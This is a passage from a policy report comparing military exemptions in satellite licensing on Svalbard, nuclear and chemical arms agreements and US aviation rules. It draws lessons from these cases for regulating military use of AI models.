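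The case shows that Nkom could detect a problem at a Norwegian company and was prepared to punish the company for missing paperwork, without having to prove what the satellites were for. It is unclear whether the fines are too small to deter a company of KSAT's size, because the later breaches may have happened before KSAT received the first fine.

### The Chinese imaging satellites

The most serious challenge to the test comes from satellites that Norway has reportedly approved. Defence24, a Polish defence news site, reports that KSAT has permission to serve 42 satellites belonging to Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that sells images of the Earth. The number does not come directly from Nkom, so it is less reliable than the March report's findings.

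Chang Guang's links to the Chinese state are better documented. The government of Jilin province and a state research institute founded the company in 2014, and the institute reportedly serves China's national defence. Defense One's *A closer look at the Chinese space company* (2025) describes the company as nominally private but close to the party-state and the military. US officials have accused it of supplying images that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used to target ships in the Red Sea. The United States has sanctioned the company for supplying Russia's military industry, and the EU and others have also imposed sanctions on it.

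John Strand, a Danish telecommunications consultant, told reporters that even applying to serve such satellites was "absurd". He noted that KSAT had applied in 2023, well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. KSAT said that Nkom's threatened fine was unrelated to Chang Guang's satellites.

Even if the report is right, Nkom could have applied Section 7 correctly. The test does not exclude a satellite just because its owner has military ties. A satellite that photographs farms, ports and cities for paying customers has an obvious civilian function, and much the same could be said of American and European imaging satellites whose operators sell to armed forces. Excluding every company with military customers would leave Svalbard with few imaging satellites to serve.

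Strand's objection is still reasonable as a point about security policy. A regulator that considers only whether a satellite is specifically military may approve something the public finds alarming. Sanctions law or the foreign ministry would have to deal with the separate question of whether a Norwegian company should help a firm under sanctions. The accusation about the Houthis matters under Section 7 only if Chang Guang made images available solely to armed groups or wanted to download them mainly for military use. Nkom would struggle to prove either from antenna logs, which would show when a satellite made contact but not who bought the images.

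### Data that becomes military later

The test's main weakness is that it must classify satellites and data before anyone knows how people will use the images. The wiki page on SvalSat gives two examples of satellites that used the station. The US armed forces bought an image from India's Technology Experiment Satellite during the war in Afghanistan, and the United States also received images of North Korean installations from South Korea's Arirang-2. An image may well have been an ordinary commercial product when it reached Svalbard and become military intelligence after the sale.

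The Norwegian government acknowledged that armed forces use freely available data extensively to plan and carry out operations. But it argued that downloading data is not closely linked to a military purpose if anyone can obtain that data. On this view, military use of a public weather forecast does not make the forecast warlike.

The argument is convincing for weather forecasts but less so for detailed images. An army with money and trained analysts can gain a great deal from images that its enemy could in theory buy too, especially if it gets them first. The government's draft partly addressed this by requiring stations to download only data that would be available freely or on commercial terms. Nkom could have also set a deadline for releasing the data, so that nobody could benefit from having it briefly to themselves. Researchers who needed exclusive access could have applied for an exemption.

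The version that Norway adopted drops the requirement and depends instead on whether the purpose is solely or primarily military. This is simpler for scientists and companies with innocent reasons to keep their data private, but harder for inspectors, who can check whether a company offers its images for sale much more easily than they can establish why it wants them.

The draft also had an emergency clause that Nkom could have used if a country that downloaded data through Svalbard went to war. The adopted regulation has no such clause, though it lets Nkom terminate a licence by written notice. A satellite's images may matter far more to an army after an invasion than they did when Nkom approved the satellite, so the power to reconsider a licence is at least as important as the original decision.

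### What a shared AI model could borrow

Norway made a vague treaty obligation workable by asking a narrower question, assigning one regulator to answer it, and requiring records that the regulator could check. An AI law could copy some of this, but comparable records would be much harder to produce for a model than for a ground station.

The narrow question of whether something exists specifically for military purposes is the easiest to apply to AI. A regulator could ask it about a version of a model, as Nkom does about satellites. A version that a contractor has trained to select targets would qualify, but a general office assistant used by an army would not. This is close to how the EU AI Act treats systems with mixed uses, but the incentives are reversed. On Svalbard, an operator wants the regulator to classify its satellite as civilian, while a supplier under the AI Act benefits from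 having its system classified as military. An AI regulator would therefore have to be as suspicious of claims that a system is military as Nkom is of claims that a satellite is civilian.

Licensing each use of a model would be unworkable, since hundreds of thousands of agents run on the Pentagon's portal alone. Licensing each version for each military network would be more realistic, since a developer supplies far fewer of these. Norway can license ground stations because they stand on land where it has authority or because a Norwegian company runs them, but the EU's AI Office has no comparable authority over an army's use of a model. A model's weights can also be copied to a closed network that no outside regulator may enter.

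Cryptographic hashes could partly do for AI models what antenna logs do for satellites. A hash is a short code computed from a file, in this case the model's weights, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. An inspector with a security clearance could compare the hash of the model on a military network with that of the version its developer tested. This would show whether the two models were the same without exposing any prompts, just as antenna logs identify a satellite without exposing its data. The inspector would still have to confirm that the military was actually using that file.

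Knowing which model an army runs helps with the norm of testing before release. It barely helps with a limit on surveillance, because the army can use the same model to summarise supply reports and to assemble files on protesters. Records of what people asked the model would help, but they would contain secrets that armed forces want to protect. An inspector also could not check those records against anything outside the operator's control, because they have no equivalent of published orbits.

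It also matters who keeps the records. On Svalbard, the company that runs the antennas keeps them, not the satellite's owner. OpenAI's classified deployment is somewhat similar, since the company says it runs the safety software. Claude Gov was closer to an arrangement in which the satellite's owner keeps the only log.

Norway's refusal of the American satellite also avoided the complaint about a private veto that the Department of War made against Anthropic. A public regulator, rather than KSAT, decided which military satellites were acceptable, under a published rule that applied to every applicant. KSAT could therefore tell a rejected customer that the law left it no choice. American AI developers could say the same to the department only if Congress wrote such a rule.

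## Military and dual-use exemptions in nuclear and chemical agreements

On Svalbard, an outside regulator decides whether a satellite's purpose is military. Nuclear and chemical agreements mostly leave that decision, at least at first, to the government that wants the exemption. India used this discretion in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. Exporting countries later made that justification much harder to use by attaching conditions to their sales. Clear treaty wording and laboratory evidence have been less effective in Ukraine, where tear gas is repeatedly found at the front despite a ban on its use in war.

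### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1955 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS. The United States agreed to supply the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. As it runs, this kind of reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in other reactors or in bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, CIRUS started up in July 1960 and produced most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test.

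India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", a clause that Abraham and Ramana quote in their account of the test. It made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither promise ruled out explosions. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, reports that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives.

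The idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion was more credible at the time than it sounds now. American and Soviet engineers were testing nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, offered its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But Abraham and Ramana point out that a peaceful nuclear explosive works in the same way as a weapon, so a country that learns to make one can make the other. American officials called India's plans for a peaceful explosive "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability.

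India alone judged whether its purpose was peaceful. The United States had warned it in 1970 that a nuclear explosion would not count as a peaceful use of American heavy water, according to a diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test (Schneider, 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). The warning did not change the contract. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no inspectors at CIRUS. Dawn reports that the agency's safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor.

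The people who saw warning signs of India's nuclear test had no power to stop it. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* describes a telegram in which Canadian experts told American diplomats that India had irradiated some of its fuel only lightly. Plutonium from such fuel is better for weapons, because longer irradiation adds isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. The experts thought India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, about twice what the Nagasaki bomb contained. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India began to suspect a test in spring 1973.

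India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design, according to a report by Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment that Dawn covered.

Exporters responded by changing their terms. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. The US government first covered up the role of its heavy water, according to *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, an article reposted on a defence forum. When Congress found out, it passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, which made most nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons conditional on IAEA inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. Exporting countries also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its 1978 guidelines, members were to sell sensitive items only to governments that explicitly promised not to use them for any nuclear explosive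 device, so buyers could no longer rely on their own definition of "peaceful".

Treaties closed the gap for some countries but not others. The NPT already barred members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive device, but India never joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, but it has not entered into force and India has not signed it.

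The new export rules probably slowed India's programme, but India openly tested weapons in 1998. In 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their rule on full inspection because they wanted to trade with it. The rules did more to discredit the claim that a nuclear test was for civilian purposes. Pakistan and North Korea have both carried out their first nuclear tests since 1974, and neither made that claim.

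### Fuel for submarines

Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons let the IAEA account for and inspect their nuclear material. Nearly all their agreements with the agency follow INFCIRC/153, a standard text from 1972. The text is meant to detect diversion to explosives, so it does not forbid nuclear-powered naval ships. Inspectors would have trouble following the fuel into a submarine, whose design and movements are secret. Paragraph 14 therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use that does not involve explosives.

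The state first tells the IAEA how it plans to use the nuclear material. It must confirm that the plan does not break any promise to use the material only peacefully, and that it will not make explosives from the material while inspection is suspended. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when inspection will stop and resume. The state must keep the agency informed of the amount and composition of the material outside inspection. Inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

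Under paragraph 14, the state judges the purpose of the military activity, while the IAEA accounts for the nuclear material. The IAEA can negotiate over timing, procedures and reports, but it cannot approve or reject the activity or demand classified information about it.

A government could declare that uranium is in a submarine but put it in a bomb. American and British submarines use highly enriched uranium that is also suitable for weapons, and a reactor core can contain hundreds of kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a core with 400 kilograms would hold enough for about 16.

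#### Australia and Brazil

Australia plans to buy and build eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS partnership. The IAEA (2023) confirmed that Australia may use inspected nuclear material for the submarines if it makes an arrangement with the agency. Australia and the IAEA had not finished that arrangement by June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). Officials were still discussing the new facilities and how to divide them into areas where inspectors can measure everything that enters and leaves. Meanwhile, the IAEA has been visiting relevant sites and taking environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared nuclear work.

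The AUKUS governments promise that the International Atomic Energy Agency will be able to confirm at every stage that Australia has not diverted any nuclear material, which is ambitious because inspectors cannot simply open a naval reactor. But Australia has good answers to the concern that it could use the fuel to build a bomb. It will receive the fuel in sealed reactor units that need no refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a weapon, it would have to cut open a reactor and process the fuel in a plant it does not have.

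The three countries' agreement also bars Britain and the United States from transferring nuclear material until Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA, as the Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna has told the agency's Board of Governors. Canada set no comparable condition before it supplied CIRUS.

The dispute in Vienna is partly about who else should have a say in these arrangements. China keeps putting the matter on the Board's agenda, and the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) shows that Britain was still answering criticism there in September 2026. InDepthNews published a critic's argument that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for later applicants, perhaps including Japan and South Korea. The Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna replies that the NPT's drafters foresaw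 naval propulsion and that the IAEA may negotiate with any member in confidence. Australia is right about the procedure, but if later applicants are going to copy these terms, other governments have a legitimate interest in seeing them before they take effect.

Brazil is a harder case because it can enrich its own uranium, so no supplier can withhold the fuel. According to the IAEA (2024), Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to discuss special procedures under Article 13 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14. It made its first proposal in May 2022, according to Brazil (2022). Brazil, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency were still working on the procedures in 2025, when the Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna welcomed their cooperation in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium,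 which cannot be used directly in a bomb, but this is less reassuring than it would be in a country that could not enrich the uranium further.

No country has yet run a submarine under paragraph 14. When Brazil opened its talks, International Business Times reported that India was the only country outside the five recognised nuclear powers with a nuclear submarine, and India is not in the NPT. The exemption has therefore done no harm in more than fifty years, but mainly because nuclear submarines are very expensive and hard to build.

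### Nuclear stocks that the security treaty leaves out

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, is meant to prevent theft and sabotage rather than cheating by governments. It originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, also requires members to protect civilian material within their borders, but it excludes anything "used or retained for military purposes". "Retained" covers stored material that may never go into a weapon, and each government decides which of its material is retained for military purposes.

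The exclusion covers most weapons-usable nuclear material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, put the military share at 83 percent in 2015, which is still the standard estimate. Civilian plutonium stocks have grown since then, so the share may now be a little lower. The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016) gives a higher figure, 97 to 98 percent, because it counts only highly enriched uranium. Several governments keep their stockpiles secret, so outsiders cannot calculate either figure exactly.

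Supporters of the exclusion can argue that armed forces guard their material well and that publishing the details would help thieves. NTI's *Understanding Non-Civilian Nuclear Materials* argues that much of this material is outside weapons, and that soldiers do not guard all of it. Civilian contractors were guarding the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in 2012 when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached a building full of highly enriched uranium. They never got near the uranium, but investigators found broken cameras and guards who had ignored alarms, problems that an outside review should catch.

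Governments have mostly offered promises about the excluded material. At a 2014 nuclear security summit, they committed to securing "all materials". NTI's *Fostering Nuclear Security Leadership and Innovation* proposed that they protect military material to at least the same standard as comparable civilian material. A report by the IISS and James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) likewise recommended that states voluntarily apply civilian standards, hold exercises and publish more. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution does require every state to protect nuclear material effectively, but lets each state decide what that means.

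American money achieved more than these promises did. From the 1990s, the United States paid for fences, detectors and better storage at Russian nuclear sites, including military ones, until Russia ended most of the work around 2014. Russia also diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from weapons into fuel for American power stations, which reduced the exempt stock even though the exemption itself stayed the same.

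### A chemical ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Under this general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the convention permits and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A water company may own a tanker of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into shells. The ban also covers toxic chemicals that have yet to be invented, because it doesn't depend on the convention's lists, which mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check.

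The condition on types and quantities keeps the test from depending entirely on stated intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but a truckload would be hard to justify for that purpose.

The convention's permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which lets police use tear gas. A separate rule forbids armed forces to use riot-control agents as a method of warfare, so here the convention is stricter with soldiers than with civilian authorities, the opposite of the EU AI Act. One reason is that tear gas in battle can drive soldiers out of cover so that the enemy can shoot them. Another is that troops who see an unknown gas may assume it is lethal and respond with something deadlier.

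#### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the fourth day, Russian security forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the sedatives. British government scientists later found carfentanil and remifentanil, two relatives of fentanyl, in samples from survivors.

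Russia could reasonably describe its use of the gas as law enforcement. The militants were criminals on its own territory, and they had explosives they might have set off among the hostages. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had planned the rescue and medical care badly.

Still, the drug differed from tear gas, which irritates the eyes and airways for a short time. Drugs of this kind act on the central nervous system and can stop a person's breathing. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, warned that such drugs can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The gas spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the police need it to work fast, so a dose that knocks out a militant at the back of a hall may kill a child beside the air vent.

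In December 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that spraying aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement. The decision, recorded in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), did not change the treaty's text. It passed by 85 votes to 10, according to the US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report*, and the United States had pressed for it partly out of concern that Russia and Iran were developing such drugs for offensive use.

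Russia's envoy objected that the decision did not list the chemicals it banned and that about 10,000 substances used in farming, medicine and other fields might qualify, TASS reported. Iran (2021) complained of "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". These objections are weaker than they look because the decision covers only one way of delivering a drug for one purpose. It expressly does not address other permitted uses, so hospitals can still give patients fentanyl. A list would also have encouraged governments to look for drugs that were not on it.

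The decision's main weakness is that ten governments voted against it. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that they may not feel constrained by it. The decision also came 19 years after the siege, and until then every government could decide for itself whether such drugs were a legitimate police tool.

#### Tear gas in Ukraine

The ban on tear gas in war never had this ambiguity, but evidence from Ukraine suggests that a clear ban has not been enough to prevent its use. OPCW laboratories have found CS, a common tear gas, in three sets of samples. The first set came from a trench where investigators had collected a grenade and stained soil (OPCW, 2024). The laboratories then found CS in grenades from dugouts and a resting position, and Ukraine had linked these grenades to three incidents in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

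The third investigation, in the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), shows how carefully the organisation works. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at a small drone, which crashed about 50 metres from their dugout. They found two grenades with it. OPCW staff interviewed six people, checked the time stamps on photographs and messages, and confirmed who had held each of seven samples since the incident. Two laboratories tested the samples independently and found CS or related chemicals in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them, but only very low levels in soil from about 15 metres away.

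The OPCW's visits did not establish who had used the gas. They had no mandate to identify the source of the grenades, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Ukraine tried to identify the user in a 79-page November 2026 report on a September 2024 attack. The Associated Press described the investigation as the first to link the gas to Russia's military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops.

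*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed the Telegram post as a fabrication. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, according to *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026). That is good evidence that investigators handled the samples properly, but it is not an OPCW finding that Russia dropped the grenade.

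Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents since 2022 and says that troops needed medical attention in 3,000 of them. In March, Ukraine (2026) put the total at more than 12,500. The OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a handful of the incidents, so the total relies on Ukraine's own reporting. But Western intelligence agencies have described the same tactic, in which Russian forces use gas to drive troops into the open and then shoot them, according to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

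Thirty-four countries and the EU responded by calling for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* points to a stronger procedure than the visits so far. The OPCW must investigate immediately if a country formally requests help because an enemy has used riot-control agents against it.

Russia denies the attacks instead of defending them as lawful, so the wording has partly worked. The exemption for police causes a more practical problem because it keeps tear gas in legal production worldwide. Armies can therefore obtain the gas easily, and inspectors cannot treat a warehouse full of it as evidence of a crime.

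### What contained the exemptions

| Exemption | Who judged the purpose | How governments used it | What contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful" nuclear explosions | India | One test, in 1974 | Export rules, and the NPT for its members |
| Submarine fuel | The state; the IAEA negotiates procedures | No submarine has yet run under it | Cost and, for Australia, supply conditions |
| Military nuclear stocks | Each state | Continuously, for most weapons-usable material | Voluntary pledges and smaller stocks |
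| Sedative aerosols for police | Each state, until 2021 | The Moscow siege, in 2002 | A majority decision that ten states opposed |
| Tear gas for police, but not for war | Each state, with OPCW tests afterwards | Evidence of battlefield use in Ukraine | Very little so far |

Narrower wording leaves governments fewer excuses. Once the suppliers' rules referred to any nuclear explosive device, a government gained nothing by calling its device peaceful. But the tear gas rule was always narrow, and someone apparently broke it anyway. A precise rule makes a breach easier to prove, but other governments still have to punish it.

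Inspection has done less to limit military use than one might expect. Inspectors at CIRUS could have reported that India was removing fuel early, but Canada and the United States already had reason to worry and did little until after India's 1974 nuclear test. In Ukraine, laboratories confirmed what the gas was after soldiers had breathed it. Inspection might do more in Australia, because the suppliers can act on the results before they deliver anything.

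A supplier's refusal works best when the buyer cannot make the product and the refusal comes before delivery. Australia meets both conditions. Brazil makes its own fuel and any industrial country can make tear gas, so refusing to sell them would achieve little. In India's case, the refusal came too late, and exporters dropped part of it when it became inconvenient.

These cases are too few to prove that supply conditions are the decisive factor. Cost alone might explain why nobody has misused submarine fuel, since there are much cheaper ways to obtain material for a bomb.

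### Where software differs

If someone takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a store, an inspector with good scales can notice by weighing what is left. A similar check of a model's weights would not reveal copying, because copying leaves the original unchanged. Paragraph 14 also assumes that fuel leaves peaceful use and later returns, but a hospital and an army can use the same model at the same time.

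Refusing to supply a model is also less effective once the customer has a copy. CIRUS depended on outside help for its heavy water, and power reactors need fuel and spare parts for decades, so a nuclear exporter can still put pressure on a buyer after the sale. An army that already has a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers has more leverage than any reactor exporter, because it can end access in seconds.

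Nuclear exporters also agreed on common guidelines, so a government that wanted to replace a strict uranium supplier in 1978 had to find an exporter willing to ignore them. The US Department of War, by contrast, could replace Anthropic with suppliers that accepted looser terms.

Evidence is also harder to collect for AI models than for chemical agents. A laboratory can identify traces of CS, a tear gas, in soil weeks later, but an outside investigator usually cannot tell from a list of targets which model helped to write it.

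The general purpose criterion would be easier to apply to AI, because it does not depend on scarcity. Like Norway's test for satellites, it would let a regulator consider more than the stated purpose. For example, a ministry would struggle to justify calling its model an office assistant if it had linked the model to drone cameras. Quantity would be much less informative, since a single copy of a model can serve a whole army.

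## Whether military exemptions make civilians less safe

A military exemption makes civilians less safe if those who use the same AI system as the military lose protection they would have had without the exemption. This is a narrower claim than saying that exempt militaries do harm, for example to people in a war zone.

Military exemptions could harm civilians in several ways. Military activity could directly injure civilians who share the same airspace or computer networks. Civilian regulators and buyers could come to accept the lower military standard, as Khlaaf and West predict. Or a company could relax its rules for everyone to win military customers. Aviation is a good place to look for direct harm because airliners and military helicopters fly near each other every day and independent investigators examine the crashes.

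### Military flights in civilian airspace

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of modern civil aviation, applies to civil aircraft but not to "state aircraft", which include military, customs and police aircraft. But Article 3(d) requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they make rules for their state aircraft. Maluf-Mas (2025) reads this as a duty to regulate state aircraft so that they do not endanger civil ones. The treaty doesn't specify how much regard is due, but the EU AI Act's military exclusion has no such condition.

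In the United States, the main dispute has been about a technology called ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its identity, position, altitude and speed every second. Air traffic controllers receive the signal, as do nearby pilots whose aircraft have a receiver, called ADS-B In. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered aircraft in the busiest airspace to have ADS-B Out by January 2020 and to keep it on at all times, with no exception for national security.

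Anyone with a cheap receiver can also pick up these signals, and websites use them to show flights live, so a drug smuggler could watch a surveillance plane approach. The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) therefore let government agencies switch off the broadcast on sensitive missions. The FAA let each agency decide which missions qualified, and approved missions in broad categories instead of flight by flight. It expected agencies not to use the exemption routinely, and it expected "no impact to safety".

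Some units used the exemption for all their missions in the Washington area. In a June 2023 letter, the Department of Defense wrote that the Army's aviation brigade at Fort Belvoir and a Marine helicopter squadron flew "100 percent of their missions with the ADS-B off." Senator Maria Cantwell quoted this in a 2025 letter to Hegseth, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The DOD helicopter involved in January's fatal DCA accident was not transmitting*. Her office had also heard of military aircraft flying without broadcasting their location over a university recruiting event and over funerals at Arlington Cemetery, though a funeral flyover probably doesn't require secrecy.

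### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter's pilot was on an annual evaluation flight. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, which the exemption allowed because the department considered the route sensitive.

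The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the exemption did not cause it. Homendy (2026) set out the board's analysis for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The missing broadcast "did not contribute to this accident", because radar already showed the controller where the helicopter was and the airliner had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast.

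The crew may have tried to broadcast the helicopter's position. About eight minutes before the collision, the transponder switched to a mode that should have started ADS-B Out, but its settings were wrong, probably since installation in April 2023. According to ArcaMax, the helicopter had sent no ADS-B data to an FAA ground station for 730 days. The Army had no regular check that would have found the fault, and an inspection after the crash found incorrect settings on several other helicopters in the battalion. The exemption may have helped hide the problem, since a unit that always flies with the broadcast off has little reason to notice that it doesn't work.

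The board put most of the blame on the civilian regulator. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to a runway approach that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The Black Hawk was above that limit, at about 278 feet. After a near miss in 2013, local controllers had suggested moving or removing that part of the route, but the FAA did not act. Applying every civilian rule to the Army would not have corrected the route.

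The Army's separate approach to safety did contribute to the collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists among the contributing factors the Army's lack of a fully implemented safety management system, an organised way to find and deal with hazards before they cause an accident. US law required the airline to have such a system. The Army did not collect flight data that could have shown its helicopters regularly exceeding the route's maximum height. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year, although radar data from 2018 to early 2025 show 348 occasions when a helicopter on the routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airliner or other aeroplane.

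This is the best evidence in the case that separate military rules endangered civilians, but part of the problem was that nobody enforced the military rules that existed. The Army was failing to meet the department's own requirements for monitoring safety. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

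The board still wanted military crews to broadcast more often. Collision-avoidance equipment that uses ADS-B works best when every aircraft transmits. An aircraft that doesn't transmit is also harder to identify after a near miss, so its operator may never learn that it alarmed an airline crew. At the board's hearing, a manager of medical helicopters in Washington said that flights without the broadcast added "an unacceptable layer of complexity and risk", according to AIN (2025).

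The exemption will also become more dangerous to civilians as their own equipment improves. In the board's simulation, a system using ADS-B In would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. Little of that benefit was available in 2025, partly because the FAA had declined to require more receivers. Once most airliners have them, pilots will miss a warning they would otherwise expect whenever a nearby helicopter isn't broadcasting its position.

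The aviation evidence therefore partly supports the claim about direct harm. The exemption increased the risk to civilians in shared airspace, but the investigators did not attribute any of the 67 deaths to it.

### How Congress responded

The Army kept the exemption but began to use it less. Crews had been combining ordinary training with practice landings at sensitive sites, so they left the broadcast off for the whole flight. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they now do the two on separate flights. This suggests that a much narrower exemption could have protected the Army's secrets.

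The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would limit the exemption, in December 2025. The Pentagon withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026, according to OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026). The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, just short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required, according to the Washington Examiner's *House fails to pass ROTOR Act after Pentagon raises late objections* (2026). The bill's lead senators responded that they had already added language, at the Pentagon's request, to protect classified flights, according to Task & Purpose.

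House and Senate negotiators agreed on civilian equipment first. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported on 18 November that they were still discussing the military provisions. The negotiators announced a full agreement on 7 December. Congress had not yet voted when Scripps News published *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

The agreed text would end the exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The FAA would review the exceptions every year, and government auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. Military and civilian aircraft that must broadcast would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Daleo, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, 2026).

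The bill still allows for flights that need to be secret, but makes it harder for an agency to call every flight secret. An AI law could do the same by having a defence ministry report how many AI systems it treats as exempt, and for what broad kinds of work, without revealing what any of them does. If the ministry exempted all its AI office assistants, legislators would at least find out before an accident.

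### Reactors without a civilian licence

A military exemption doesn't have to mean lower safety, and the US Navy's nuclear reactors are a good example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses America's civilian power reactors but not the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Naval Reactors, a joint programme of the Navy and the Department of Energy, sets and enforces the standards for those. The programme has accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation since the 1950s, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that significantly affected the public.

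Much of this record comes from the programme itself, which defines a reactor accident fairly narrowly. The definition excludes the 1963 loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which killed 129 people. A reactor shutdown may have left the crew without enough power to surface. But the civilian commission has reviewed new naval designs as an adviser, and congressional auditors who examined the programme's land-based sites in 1991 found no significant deficiencies. A large radioactive release in a harbour such as San Diego's would also be hard to hide.

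Naval Reactors has features that the Army's helicopter brigade lacked. One organisation is responsible for a reactor from its design to its disposal. Its director serves for eight years, much longer than a typical military posting, and so has to face the consequences of earlier decisions. The Navy also needs permission, or at least goodwill, to bring nuclear ships into ports, and an accident could quickly destroy either.

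The Army's reactor programme had no civilian licence either, and its record was worse. In January 1961 a small prototype in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The exemption was much the same in both services, so it cannot explain the difference. A capable authority with the power to stop unsafe work is a better explanation, though two programmes are too few to prove it.

### Whether a lower military standard spreads

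In the case of aircraft position broadcasts, low military standards did not lower civilian ones. The FAA never told airlines that they could switch off their broadcasts because Army helicopters had, and Congress is now trying to move the military closer to the civilian rule.

Military practice can also raise civilian standards. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine. The companies wanted the Navy's habits of training and discipline, even though naval reactors were outside the civilian licensing system.

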